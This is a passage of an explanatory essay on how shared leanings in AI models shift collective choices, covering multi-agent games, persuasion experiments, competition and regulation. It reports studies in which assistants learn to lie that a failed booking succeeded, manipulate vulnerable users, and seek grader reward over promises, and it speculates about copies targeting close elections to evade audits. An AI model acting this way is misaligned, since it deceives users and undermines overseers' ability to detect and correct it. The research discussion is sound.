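The assistant that isn't retrained doubles the average use of the phrase and halves the gap between the authors. Retraining eliminates the shift in the average, but the authors still end up more alike than they started. The shift disappears because the assistant learns from authors who use the phrase less than it does, so its own rate falls until it matches their average preference of 20%.

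This works only if authors keep some preference of their own and the developer retrains only on their text. If their preferences drifted toward the assistant's, part of its original lean would remain. In practice, developers also shape a model's style in post-training, which could put the same lean back into every new version. Authors who move less toward the assistant have more influence on where it settles. If the first author moved 80% of the way toward it and the second only 20%, the retrained assistant would settle at 26%, closer to the second author's preference.

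Personal assistants can preserve lasting differences between writers, because each assistant partly follows its own writer. Thejaswi and colleagues also found that writers may conform more than is good for the group. Each writer gains from clear, standard prose but ignores the value her distinctive style has for others. This resembles the hiring paradox, where each firm gained by using the shared algorithm but both ended up worse off. All these results come from mathematics and simulations with invented data, so they show what could happen under each arrangement but do not measure how strongly real writers conform.

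### When models coordinate with one another

AI agents increasingly work with other agents, and they may have to agree on something, such as a name or a file format. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a group of identical models settles on the option that a single copy prefers.

In the game Flint and colleagues used, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues with new pairs until nearly everyone agrees. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole group. The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words, some of them socially sensitive. Most of the results come from simulations that used choice probabilities taken from the models, and the simulations'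 results closely matched those of games between the models themselves.

Groups of 24 agents sometimes enlarged a preference that single agents already had. Other groups nearly always agreed on the same word even though their members had no initial preference, or settled on the word their members had at first disfavoured. With the pair "her" and "his", single agents from all four models had nearly the same starting tendencies, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his".

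A group can reverse its members' starting preference because that preference affects only each agent's first choice, and later choices depend on how the agent responds to what it remembers. If agents pick A 55% of the time when they have no history, but switch to B more readily than to A after a mixture of successes and failures, the group may start with a majority for A and still end up with B. In a simpler version of the game, where each agent's bias stays fixed whatever it remembers, a group can only enlarge the starting preference.

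Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 every time. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one. In one case, groups reversed the individual preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

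The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair. Large groups of Llama agents never reached agreement on two of the pairs.

Most research on model preferences tests one copy of a model at a time, and could therefore give the wrong answer about a group. This matters only when agents respond to one another, which doesn't happen across a million separate chatbot conversations. The game is also far simpler than most real work, since every agent came from the same model, any agent could meet any other, and there were only two words to choose from. Agents from different companies might cancel out one another's tendencies, or the most persistent might win.

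### What researchers have observed in people

The theory is better developed than the evidence from human populations. Researchers have tested Friedkin and Johnsen's original model against the opinions of real groups, with some success, but without an AI between the speakers. The human copying chains used drawings and invented languages. Nobody has yet measured an amplification factor for AI edits on a real social network, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study to do so.

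The most direct signs of change are in language. Thejaswi and colleagues cite large studies that found shifts in word frequency and more of the stylistic habits of language models in scientific papers. This could happen without people copying each other, because scientists may paste in a model's sentences. It would be better evidence of amplification if people adopted the same words in conversation after reading them in someone else's work.

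Testing for amplification also requires a different experiment from the ones that suit purchases or votes. Suppose a social network offered an editing tool to a random half of its users and later compared the opinions of the two halves. In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, edits affect readers, and both halves read the same posts. Their opinions would shift equally, so the comparison would show no effect, however large the shift. The network would instead have to offer the tool at random to whole communities whose members seldom read posts from the other communities.

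## Compared with influence that pursues a goal

A political campaign chooses its actions to shift vote totals. It sends volunteers to close races and changes its message when voters ignore it. A model with a uniform lean doesn't target close cases or adjust when users ignore it, even if its effect later grows because people copy one another. Both kinds of influence can shift a total by the same amount, so the size of a shift can't be used to tell which kind caused it.

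### A test for goal-directed optimisation

A system engaged in goal-directed optimisation would change its actions if they stopped producing the outcome it pursues. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The paper proposes using this adaptation to distinguish goal-directed influence from incidental influence.

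The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left in 90% of trials and gives the mouse time to learn this, a mouse that was going right for the cheese will now go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

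Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks at outcomes instead of choices. (This is not the Flint who studied groups of agents.) It describes an optimising system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and still gets there after a disturbance. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly, because it rolls back down after a push up the slope but stops at a barrier. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom will get it past the barrier too. Colliding billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. This suggests testing for optimisation by disturbing the outcome and seeing whether it returns.

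A pension form with a preset contribution of 3% fails both tests. If every employee opted out, the preset would still be 3% and saving would stay low. But the employer might notice and redesign the form, so the two together could pass.

The tests give different results for a thermostat. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer and the room returns to 20 degrees, which fits the essay's description. But if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count it together with its designers, who would have built it differently for such a heater. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and reward, because the training adapts to whatever earns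 reward but the finished system generally stops adapting.

A recommender that a company keeps retraining on clicks passes the test for pursuing clicks, because the next version shows less of whatever users stop clicking on. It is harder to tell whether the recommender also pursues changes in users' opinions, which could increase clicks if people with extreme views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues showed that this depends on where the predictions come from. If developers fit the user model to clicks made after recommendations had already influenced people, the predictions include the effect of changing people's minds. Training would then produce a different recommender if people reacted differently to the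 same articles, so the recommender's influence on opinion would count as goal-directed.

A coding agent that installs PostgreSQL fails the test for market share, since it would make the same choice if its installations had no effect on that share. It may pass the test for a working application, since it typically responds to an installation error by trying something else until the application runs. The test applies to one outcome at a time, because an agent can pursue a working application for one programmer while affecting the wider market only incidentally.

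### What aiming adds

Suppose an election has 100 districts with 200,000 voters each. Party A leads in 50 and trails in the other 50, by 500 votes in the closest, 1,500 in the next, and so on up to 49,500. A model that leans toward A moves 1,000 voters in every district from A's rival to A. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so A gains 2,000 votes on its rival in each one. A now wins the two districts where it trailed by 500 and 1,500, and the winner stays the same in the other 98.

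A campaign that could choose where to move the same 100,000 voters would start with the closest district. Overturning a 500-vote gap takes 251 voters, a 1,500-vote gap takes 751, and flipping the *n* closest districts takes 250*n*² + *n* in total. The campaign could flip 19 districts with 90,269 voters, compared with two for the uniform lean. It would then have 9,731 voters left, 20 fewer than it needs for the twentieth.

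| Districts flipped | Voters moved by a uniform lean | Voters moved by a campaign with perfect aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75,100 | 1,002 |
| 19 | 925,100 | 90,269 |
| 50 | 2,475,100 | 625,050 |

The lean has to move 75 times as many voters as the campaign does to flip two districts, about ten times as many to flip 19, and about four times as many to flip all 50. Targeting gives the campaign less of an advantage as it tries to flip more districts, because it runs out of close races.

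Greater reach can make up for the lack of aim. A campaign that tries to persuade 1% of voters and wins over 10% of them moves 20,000 votes, enough to flip eight districts. If half of all voters consult a model and its lean changes the votes of 4% of them, it moves 4,000 voters in each district and also flips eight. The model wins over a smaller share of the people it reaches, but it reaches 50 times as many.

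Perfect targeting is also unrealistic. If polls could be wrong by 8,000 votes in any district, the campaign that can move 100,000 voters would need to move 4,000 extra voters in each district it targeted, and it could be sure of only 13 districts.

A campaign benefits from choosing where to act here because each district has a threshold. In a single national vote, or a market where every sale counts equally, 100,000 switches have the same effect wherever they happen. A campaign could still save effort by finding people who are nearly indifferent, but it would lose the large advantage shown in the table. Being untargeted is therefore less of a disadvantage for an AI preference that affects purchases or software than for one that affects a legislature.

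### When training rewards influence

A system can learn to change its users even if nobody tells it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at predicting or by making its users more predictable. They call the incentive to make users more predictable "hidden" if the learning method doesn't pick up on it, and "revealed" if it does.

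Researchers tested when this happens by having a program play a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the program's score by half a point immediately but added a full point to the next round. The learning method counted only the current round's reward, so the program should not have learned to cooperate, and with ordinary training it didn't. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn in parallel and the worst 20% are regularly replaced with copies of the best 20%. The programs now often cooperated, although the rewards were the same. Copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points, so the selection step favoured them.

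On a simulated news site, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Some change would have occurred with any training method, because the simulation assumed that seeing an article increased interest in its topic. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. These were toy systems with invented users, but they show that developers can turn incidental influence into influence that training selects for, without changing what they measure.

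In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then filtered out of the training data any conversations that another model judged harmful. The assistant no longer learned to lie about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

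In another setting, users told the assistant about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and some of them gave it good ratings for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Unlike a uniform lean, this behaviour depended on which users would reward it. The users were played by language models, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward encouragement.

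### Persuasion in experiments and in everyday use

More recent experiments measure how far models can change people's opinions when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. Models told to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to rely on facts and evidence raised this by 27%, to 10.6 points.

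Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. The most successful method used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the user most. It raised the effect of a small Llama model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate earlier successful conversations had no clear effect, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reported a 73% larger change in attitudes after training on persuasive examples. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased the effect by less than a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

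Combining the best methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the factual claims in conversations that used these methods were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that such conversations also affect behaviour, including whether people sign a petition.

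Every model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was instructed to persuade, so the gains of 27% and 51% compare stronger attempts at persuasion with weaker ones. They don't measure how much more influence a persuader has than an ordinary assistant. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics.

A field experiment removed that second condition. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to use any natural opening in a conversation to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other users kept the ordinary assistant for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly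 argued against their view.

The open conversation changed attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of secret persuasion (0.034). On a yes-or-no version of one question, the open conversation produced a change of 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion a change of one point, which could easily be chance.

The secret persuader's main problem was a lack of openings. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never heard an argument. Those who did often got only a passing mention. Users whose interests gave it more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as others, but their opinions changed no more. Weak models can't explain the result, because Velez and colleagues found in a separate experiment that both models could change opinions on basic income in one open conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion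 Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from four companies and found that the Claude models tended to be the most persuasive. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the two models in the field experiment.

After five weeks, only a third of the secret persuader's users had heard an argument, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had heard one. The researchers adapted when their method wasn't working, while the assistant kept following the same instructions. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the researchers were like the thermostat's designers.

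### How the two kinds compare

When a user has to be convinced, open persuasion can have a much larger effect per person than an incidental lean. In the closest measurement for ordinary political conversations, a presidential candidate's lead shifted by about four points after American voters talked with models that had no instructions to persuade. But many leans don't have to convince anyone. When a programmer lets an agent choose a database, the choice takes effect at once, so a lean with no goal behind it can change more choices per user than a skilled persuader could.

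A lean can also reach more users, because it can act whenever a user leaves a choice open, while a persuader has to find people who will discuss its subject. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The scarcity of these conversations limits a political lean too, but not leans in coding or shopping. Strong persuasion can compensate for low reach. If an open conversation moves 21 people in 100, a company could shift the total by a percentage point by holding such conversations with only about one user in 21.

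People can resist both kinds of influence, but only a system with a goal will adapt to get around their resistance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that warning people before they talked with a persuasive model reduced its influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had read that it was biased against their party. A company determined to persuade could respond by hiding its affiliations or changing its arguments. A lean stays the same, so a warning that works against it should keep working, although the experiments with biased writing assistants showed that some warnings don't work.

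The two also respond differently to correction. If a developer halves a model's lean toward PostgreSQL, the model won't act to restore it, although the next round of training might bring it back by accident. Training that optimizes for an outcome can produce a way around the correction. After the filter blocked lying, Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned another way to avoid bad ratings. Even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased, although the model scored better on standard safety tests.

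A uniform lean affects nearly everyone, so an auditor can find it by asking the same open question many times. Behaviour that targets a few people is easier to miss. If a model manipulates only 2% of its users, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 100 users includes none of them. Williams and colleagues found that a model with this behaviour scored the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language. Secret persuasion of a whole population is easier to detect, since it has to appear in the replies. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could watch for changes in how a chatbot answers the same questions. Their own chatbot's users were slightly more likely than others to say that it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

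Responsibility is clearest when a company orders the persuasion. When the lean is incidental, Kenton and colleagues' test can be applied to the company instead of the model. Suppose a shopping assistant happens to favour a business partner's products. If the company that made it would have corrected the same lean toward a rival, the company is pursuing those sales even though the model isn't. MacAskill and Davidson compare AI companies, in a fast transition to very capable AI, to whoever hires humanity's whole future workforce. An employer doesn't intend every habit of the people it hires, but it can still be responsible for habits it could have discovered at the interview.

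### Whether training has already optimised the lean

Companies put great effort into training assistants, so it may seem wrong to call any of an assistant's habits unoptimised. If a model recommends PostgreSQL because such answers earned high ratings, training selected that recommendation.

Training reinforced the model's lean toward PostgreSQL because of approval, however, and approval can change independently of market share. Suppose programmers gave PostgreSQL high ratings because their applications worked. If the applications began to fail, ratings would fall and retraining would weaken the lean. If PostgreSQL lost half its market share while the applications kept working, ratings would stay high and the lean would persist. Approval is therefore the goal of training, and the effect on the market is a by-product.

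A model can also come to pursue approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They made copies of each version and used invented documents to teach them opposite beliefs. Some copies learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. Others learned the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a coding task.

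| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both columns used the same task, so the gap shows how much the model's behaviour depended on what it believed would earn reward. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions. This is strong evidence that training can produce a model that pursues approval, though neither version tested was the o3 that OpenAI released. It isn't evidence that the model pursues any wider social outcome.

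Approval and influence are harder to separate when approval depends on what the user does. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Training had selected for a change in users' behaviour because that change led to approval. The same would happen if a company rewarded its shopping assistant for sales. Training would then optimise the assistant's lean for its effect on total sales.

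Some preferences don't seem to come from selection for approval. Wang and colleagues gave models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work. This is hard to explain by rewards, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear, which does fit selection for approval. Such questions scored 310 Elo points lower than otherwise similar questions, meaning they would lose about 86% of comparisons with them.

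### Whether a lean could turn into a goal

Forced-choice tests suggest that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and companies are giving their models more memory and longer tasks. A model that now only favours PostgreSQL might eventually try to increase its use.

Coherent preferences alone would not make a model pursue a goal, because it can rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman's models, for example, wrote no better when their work could fund an outcome they had ranked highly. To pursue market share, a coding agent would need some belief about how its choices affect that share, and would have to choose accordingly. A record of which databases its users kept could help the agent form such a belief, but wouldn't give it a reason to act on that belief.

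Training could give a model such a goal, though the evidence so far points toward a different one, seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit such as choosing PostgreSQL earns reward in only some tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all of them. The growing gap in Højmark and colleagues' results fits this account. But a model that pursued approval would drop its lean toward PostgreSQL if it believed graders disliked that choice. Højmark and colleagues' test also can't rule out the more worrying possibility that a model seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining.

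A weak preference can also spread from one generation of models to the next without becoming a goal. MacAskill and Davidson expect each generation of AI systems to help develop the next. An agent that selects training data might favour code that looks like its own, and so pass on its preference for a particular database. That would be goal-directed only if the agent chose the code in order to pass on the preference.

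If a lean did become a goal, uniformity would make it more powerful, because every copy of the model would have the same goal and the copies could act together without communicating. In the election example, each copy could push hard if the user lives in a close district and otherwise stay neutral. The copies would then flip close to the 19 districts that the campaign flipped, rather than the two that the uniform lean flipped. An audit that pooled all users might not detect this, because moving 90,269 of 20 million voters is an average shift of 0.45%, slightly less than the 0.5% the uniform lean produced. The auditor would have to compare the model's answers in close districts with its answers in safe ones.

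Researchers could test for such a change by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. They could teach one copy of a coding agent that each installation makes PostgreSQL more popular, and another that each installation drives other programmers away from it. If both copies kept installing PostgreSQL at the same rate, the agent would still only lean towards it, without trying to make it popular. If the second copy installed it less often, the agent might be trying to make PostgreSQL popular, although it might also have concluded that an unpopular database would be bad for the programmer. Telling the agent that its user would be unaffected either way could help distinguish these explanations. The beliefs would have to come from training, as they did in the original experiment, because capable models sometimes recognise a claim in the prompt as a test and give the answer the tester seems to want.

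## What weakens a uniform preference: competition, user instructions and deliberate correction

A model with only a weak preference for an option won't act to keep that option ahead, so other influences may cancel out the preference's effect. Rival models can favor a different option, users can ask for something else, and the developer can retrain the model or edit its system prompt.

### The argument that the effect washes out

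MacAskill and Davidson think AI character matters a great deal, but they also set out the best case against their view, which is that competition will determine what characters AI systems have and human instructions will determine most of what those systems do.

A company whose assistant irritates customers or refuses work that rivals accept will lose business. Commercial pressure could therefore push companies to give their assistants much the same character, probably a very helpful one and perhaps a flattering one. It could also lead companies to sell assistants that customers can adjust, so that character would vary with users' tastes.

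User instructions weaken the effect further. A user who strongly wants something will ignore a model's objections or tell it to act differently. Many users can also get around a model's dispositions by splitting a task into parts, changing the system prompt or fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples). An organisation's leaders can set its general direction even if they check only a tiny fraction of what its AI systems do, much as chief executives do now.

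This argument is about whether a developer's choice of character matters, which is slightly different from whether a lean changes the total across users. If competition forced every company to build an assistant with the same lean toward PostgreSQL, no single developer's choice would matter, but PostgreSQL would gain more than if the assistants differed. Competition weakens a shared lean only if it makes models' leans diverge or drives customers away from models that have it.

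MacAskill and Davidson reply that the constraints are loose, since companies with very different cultures succeed and today's leading assistants differ noticeably. If AI develops quickly, markets may not have time to eliminate choices that only slightly affect profits. They also argue that some changes to a model would bring large benefits at almost no cost to its developer. Users might find an assistant's habit mildly annoying, "but not nearly enough to switch". Finally, they argue that the constraints depend on early events. The public has few firm expectations about how AI should behave, so people may come to expect whatever the first widely used assistants do, and companies will then build to that expectation.

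Competition puts the least pressure on weak leans. Users will switch assistants over a lean only if they notice it, blame the assistant for it and think switching is worth the trouble. A programmer whose assistant recommended PostgreSQL has no reason to switch if the application runs well. MacAskill and Davidson see this as a reason for optimism, because a developer can improve a model without losing customers, but it also means a developer can leave a harmful lean in place without losing them.

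Competition should work better against leans that produce visibly bad results. If the database an agent usually chose kept crashing, programmers would complain and some would switch to another agent. Leans between options that seem equally good to the user are the most likely to survive, and near-indifferent users are also most likely to follow them.

The reply about early expectations is less relevant here, because few people will ever form an expectation about which database an agent should install. It applies better to questions the public will eventually argue about, such as whether an AI should help with something legal but unethical.

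### How much instructions override

In an earlier example, a model took part in 2 million purchases, changed 5% of them and raised product A's share of the whole market by one percentage point. Suppose half of the model's users now name the product they want. If these users are typical, the shift falls to half a point. But people who name a product usually have a firm preference, and most would have ignored the model's suggestion anyway. If all 100,000 people who switched to A are in the other half, the shift is still one point.

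Instructions can also fail. In the ACES experiments, shopping agents still favoured certain positions on the page after researchers told them to ignore position. Fine-tuning and system prompts are more powerful, but businesses use them more than individual customers do. A business that builds a product on a model applies the same settings to all its customers, so it may replace the developer's preference with a uniform preference of its own.

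### When rival models offset one another

Leans can cancel out if companies' models favour different options. Suppose three models divide the market, and a lean of +3 means that a model raises option A's share among its own users by three percentage points.

| Model | Share of users | Lean toward A | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 60% | +3 | +1.8 |
| Second | 30% | −2 | −0.6 |
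| Smallest | 10% | +1 | +0.1 |
| All three | 100% | | +1.3 |

The net push is 1.3 points, compared with 3 if everyone used the largest model. To cancel the largest model's contribution completely, the other two would need an average lean of −4.5 points, because they have only 40% of the users between them.

These numbers assume that one rival happens to lean the other way. More generally, if each model's lean is an independent draw with standard deviation s, the net push has a standard deviation of s√H, where H is the sum of the squared market shares. Here H is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the typical push is 68% as large as with a single model. Three equal competitors would reduce it to 58%. If the leans have a correlation of r, the standard deviation becomes

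s√(r + (1 − r)H)

If r = 0.4, which is close to the correlations researchers have found between models' errors, the typical push with these market shares is 82% of what a single model would produce. Changing the second model's lean in the table from −2 to +2 would raise the total from 1.3 to 2.5 points.

There are good reasons to expect rival models to have similar preferences. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that different companies' models edit posts with similar biases because they learned from largely the same internet text. MacAskill and Davidson expect the few leading companies to copy whatever seems to work for the others. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* says that Anthropic's approach to shaping its model could spread to other AI companies. But coding agents from different companies sometimes favour different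 tools, so whether rivals offset one another has to be checked separately for each choice.

Offsetting also reduces only the effect on total sales. In the table, the largest model's advice leads some people to buy A, and the second model's advice leads others to buy B. Both groups buy something they would not otherwise have chosen, even though much of the effect cancels out in the sales figures.

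### Fitting the answer to the user

A single company could also make its model's leans less uniform by personalising the answers. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested what this does to people's choices. (The title borrows a slang insult for someone with conventional tastes.)

Their first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. The researchers gave GPT-4o pairs of pages that a user already followed and asked it to pick one. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised agent received her age and gender, ten other pages she followed and a summary of her posts. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

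In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts. Agents running on a newer OpenAI model then chose from the same lists. The personalised agents used a summary of each person's past ChatGPT conversations.

The table shows how far the agents' choices differed from the human baseline, measured as Cohen's *d*. A negative number means the agent's choices were more popular or less varied.

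| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: how unusual the choices were | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Films, books and podcasts: how unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts: variety of topics | +0.29 | −0.02 |

Personalisation reduced agents' pull toward popular options in both studies, and in the second, personalised agents made more unusual choices for people than people made themselves. But personalised agents gave each person a narrower range of topics than generic agents did. In both studies, they also gave people less variety than the human baseline on a separate measure based on the pages' followers or the items' descriptions.

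With Facebook pages, personalising the agent reduced the shared lean toward popular choices, but the lean was still about two-fifths as large as the generic agent's. This study was also a mild test, since both options in every pair were pages the user already followed. The second study let the agents pick things the user might never have considered, which is closer to how people use recommendations.

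Agents chose more popular and less varied items when they picked them one at a time instead of all together, and when they knew what the person had already chosen in the same category. Matz and colleagues suggest giving users a dial that controls how adventurous the agent is. Columbia Business School, where Matz works, reports that she also suggests building some randomness into the agents.

Personalisation needs information about the user's tastes, and a programmer starting her first project has no history with databases. Personalisation could also create a new uniform preference. If every agent picks what its user has liked before, they will all tend to pass over products that nobody has tried.

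### A slant from one line of a prompt

A developer who finds a preference can try to remove it. This may be easy if the preference comes from the system prompt, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found when they audited X's "Explain this post" feature. The feature uses Grok, the site's AI model, to give background on another user's post.

X had published the prompt behind the feature, so the researchers could reproduce the feature. They asked Grok to explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. They made each request five times, and each explanation contained three claims, which gave 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each claim supported abortion rights, opposed abortion or was neutral.

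When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% disagreed. When a post opposed abortion, most of the claims agreed with it and 4% disagreed. The researchers estimated that Grok agreed with anti-abortion posts 24 percentage points more often than with posts supporting abortion rights, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

The prompt contained four guidelines, and the researchers removed each in turn. One told Grok to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for bold and indifferent to approval). Including that guideline added about 20 points to the gap in support. When the researchers removed it, they found no statistically significant slant.

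The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so the audit can't show whether anyone at X intended this effect. The audit does show that a general instruction about tone can make a model lean one way on a specific subject. X could remove the line without retraining Grok, and the change would reach every user at once, but a company could add such a line just as easily.

The evidence is limited because the posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, a model did the judging, and the researchers did not test whether the explanations changed readers' opinions. The audit was possible only because X had published its prompt. If a company keeps its prompt secret, outsiders can still measure a slant but can't easily trace it to one line.

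### What European law requires

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that such biases are legal in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for slanted edits or explanations. Developers of the largest models must also assess "systemic risks", but the researchers doubt that a biased rewording would count as one, since the Act's examples include illegal, false or discriminatory content.

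The Act puts stricter rules on AI systems "intended to be used for influencing" elections or votes. These rules would not apply to a writing tool or a feature that explains posts, because neither has that purpose. But a uniform lean in such tools can still move votes without anyone intending it to.

The Act's disclosure rules mainly cover deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The only AI-written text they cover is text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

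A second law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce certain risks, including those to civic discourse and elections. This wording seems broad enough to cover a slanted AI feature. But Tsirtsis and colleagues think judges might not apply it without evidence that such features change opinions or votes, and nobody has yet tested this on a live platform. They also doubt that regulators could enforce the law against large American companies. According to a report they cite, every platform has withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body that would give researchers access to data.

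### What developers promise

Some developers have published rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the current version of the constitution the company uses in training, and warned that Claude might not always live up to it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith warn about influence at scale and want Claude to avoid encouraging "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". They also want people of all political persuasions to see Claude as fair, and they ask it not to volunteer its political opinions.

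OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its aims. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that training a model to obey only instructions the company thought good for society would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also commits OpenAI to never using system messages "to intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 version concern other subjects, such as how models should talk with teenagers.

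These rules address deliberate steering better than unintended leanings. A company could keep a promise not to slant answers intentionally and still release a model that favours one political position or one brand of running shoe. Many of the rules are also defaults that can be changed. Businesses that build on Claude can change how it handles political subjects, within limits, and developers and users can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines.

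### Choosing at random

If several options are about equally good, a developer could have the software pick among them at random. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for doing this in hiring, medicine and public benefits.

Jain and colleagues start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have a claim to something, and that fairness requires taking that claim into account. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it while the other has a 49% chance. An algorithm that always picks the patient with the better odds gives the second patient no chance of getting the kidney, although her claim is almost as strong. Broome would hold a lottery, with better odds for stronger claims. Jain and colleagues add that the survival estimates are uncertain, so a small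 difference between them may mean nothing. If many institutions rely on similar predictions, a lottery also makes it less likely that the same people lose everywhere.

A lottery might give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival over one with a 99% chance, so Jain and colleagues also consider a partial lottery. If 200 people apply for 50 places, the 25 strongest applicants get places automatically, and the next 50 enter a weighted lottery for the other 25.

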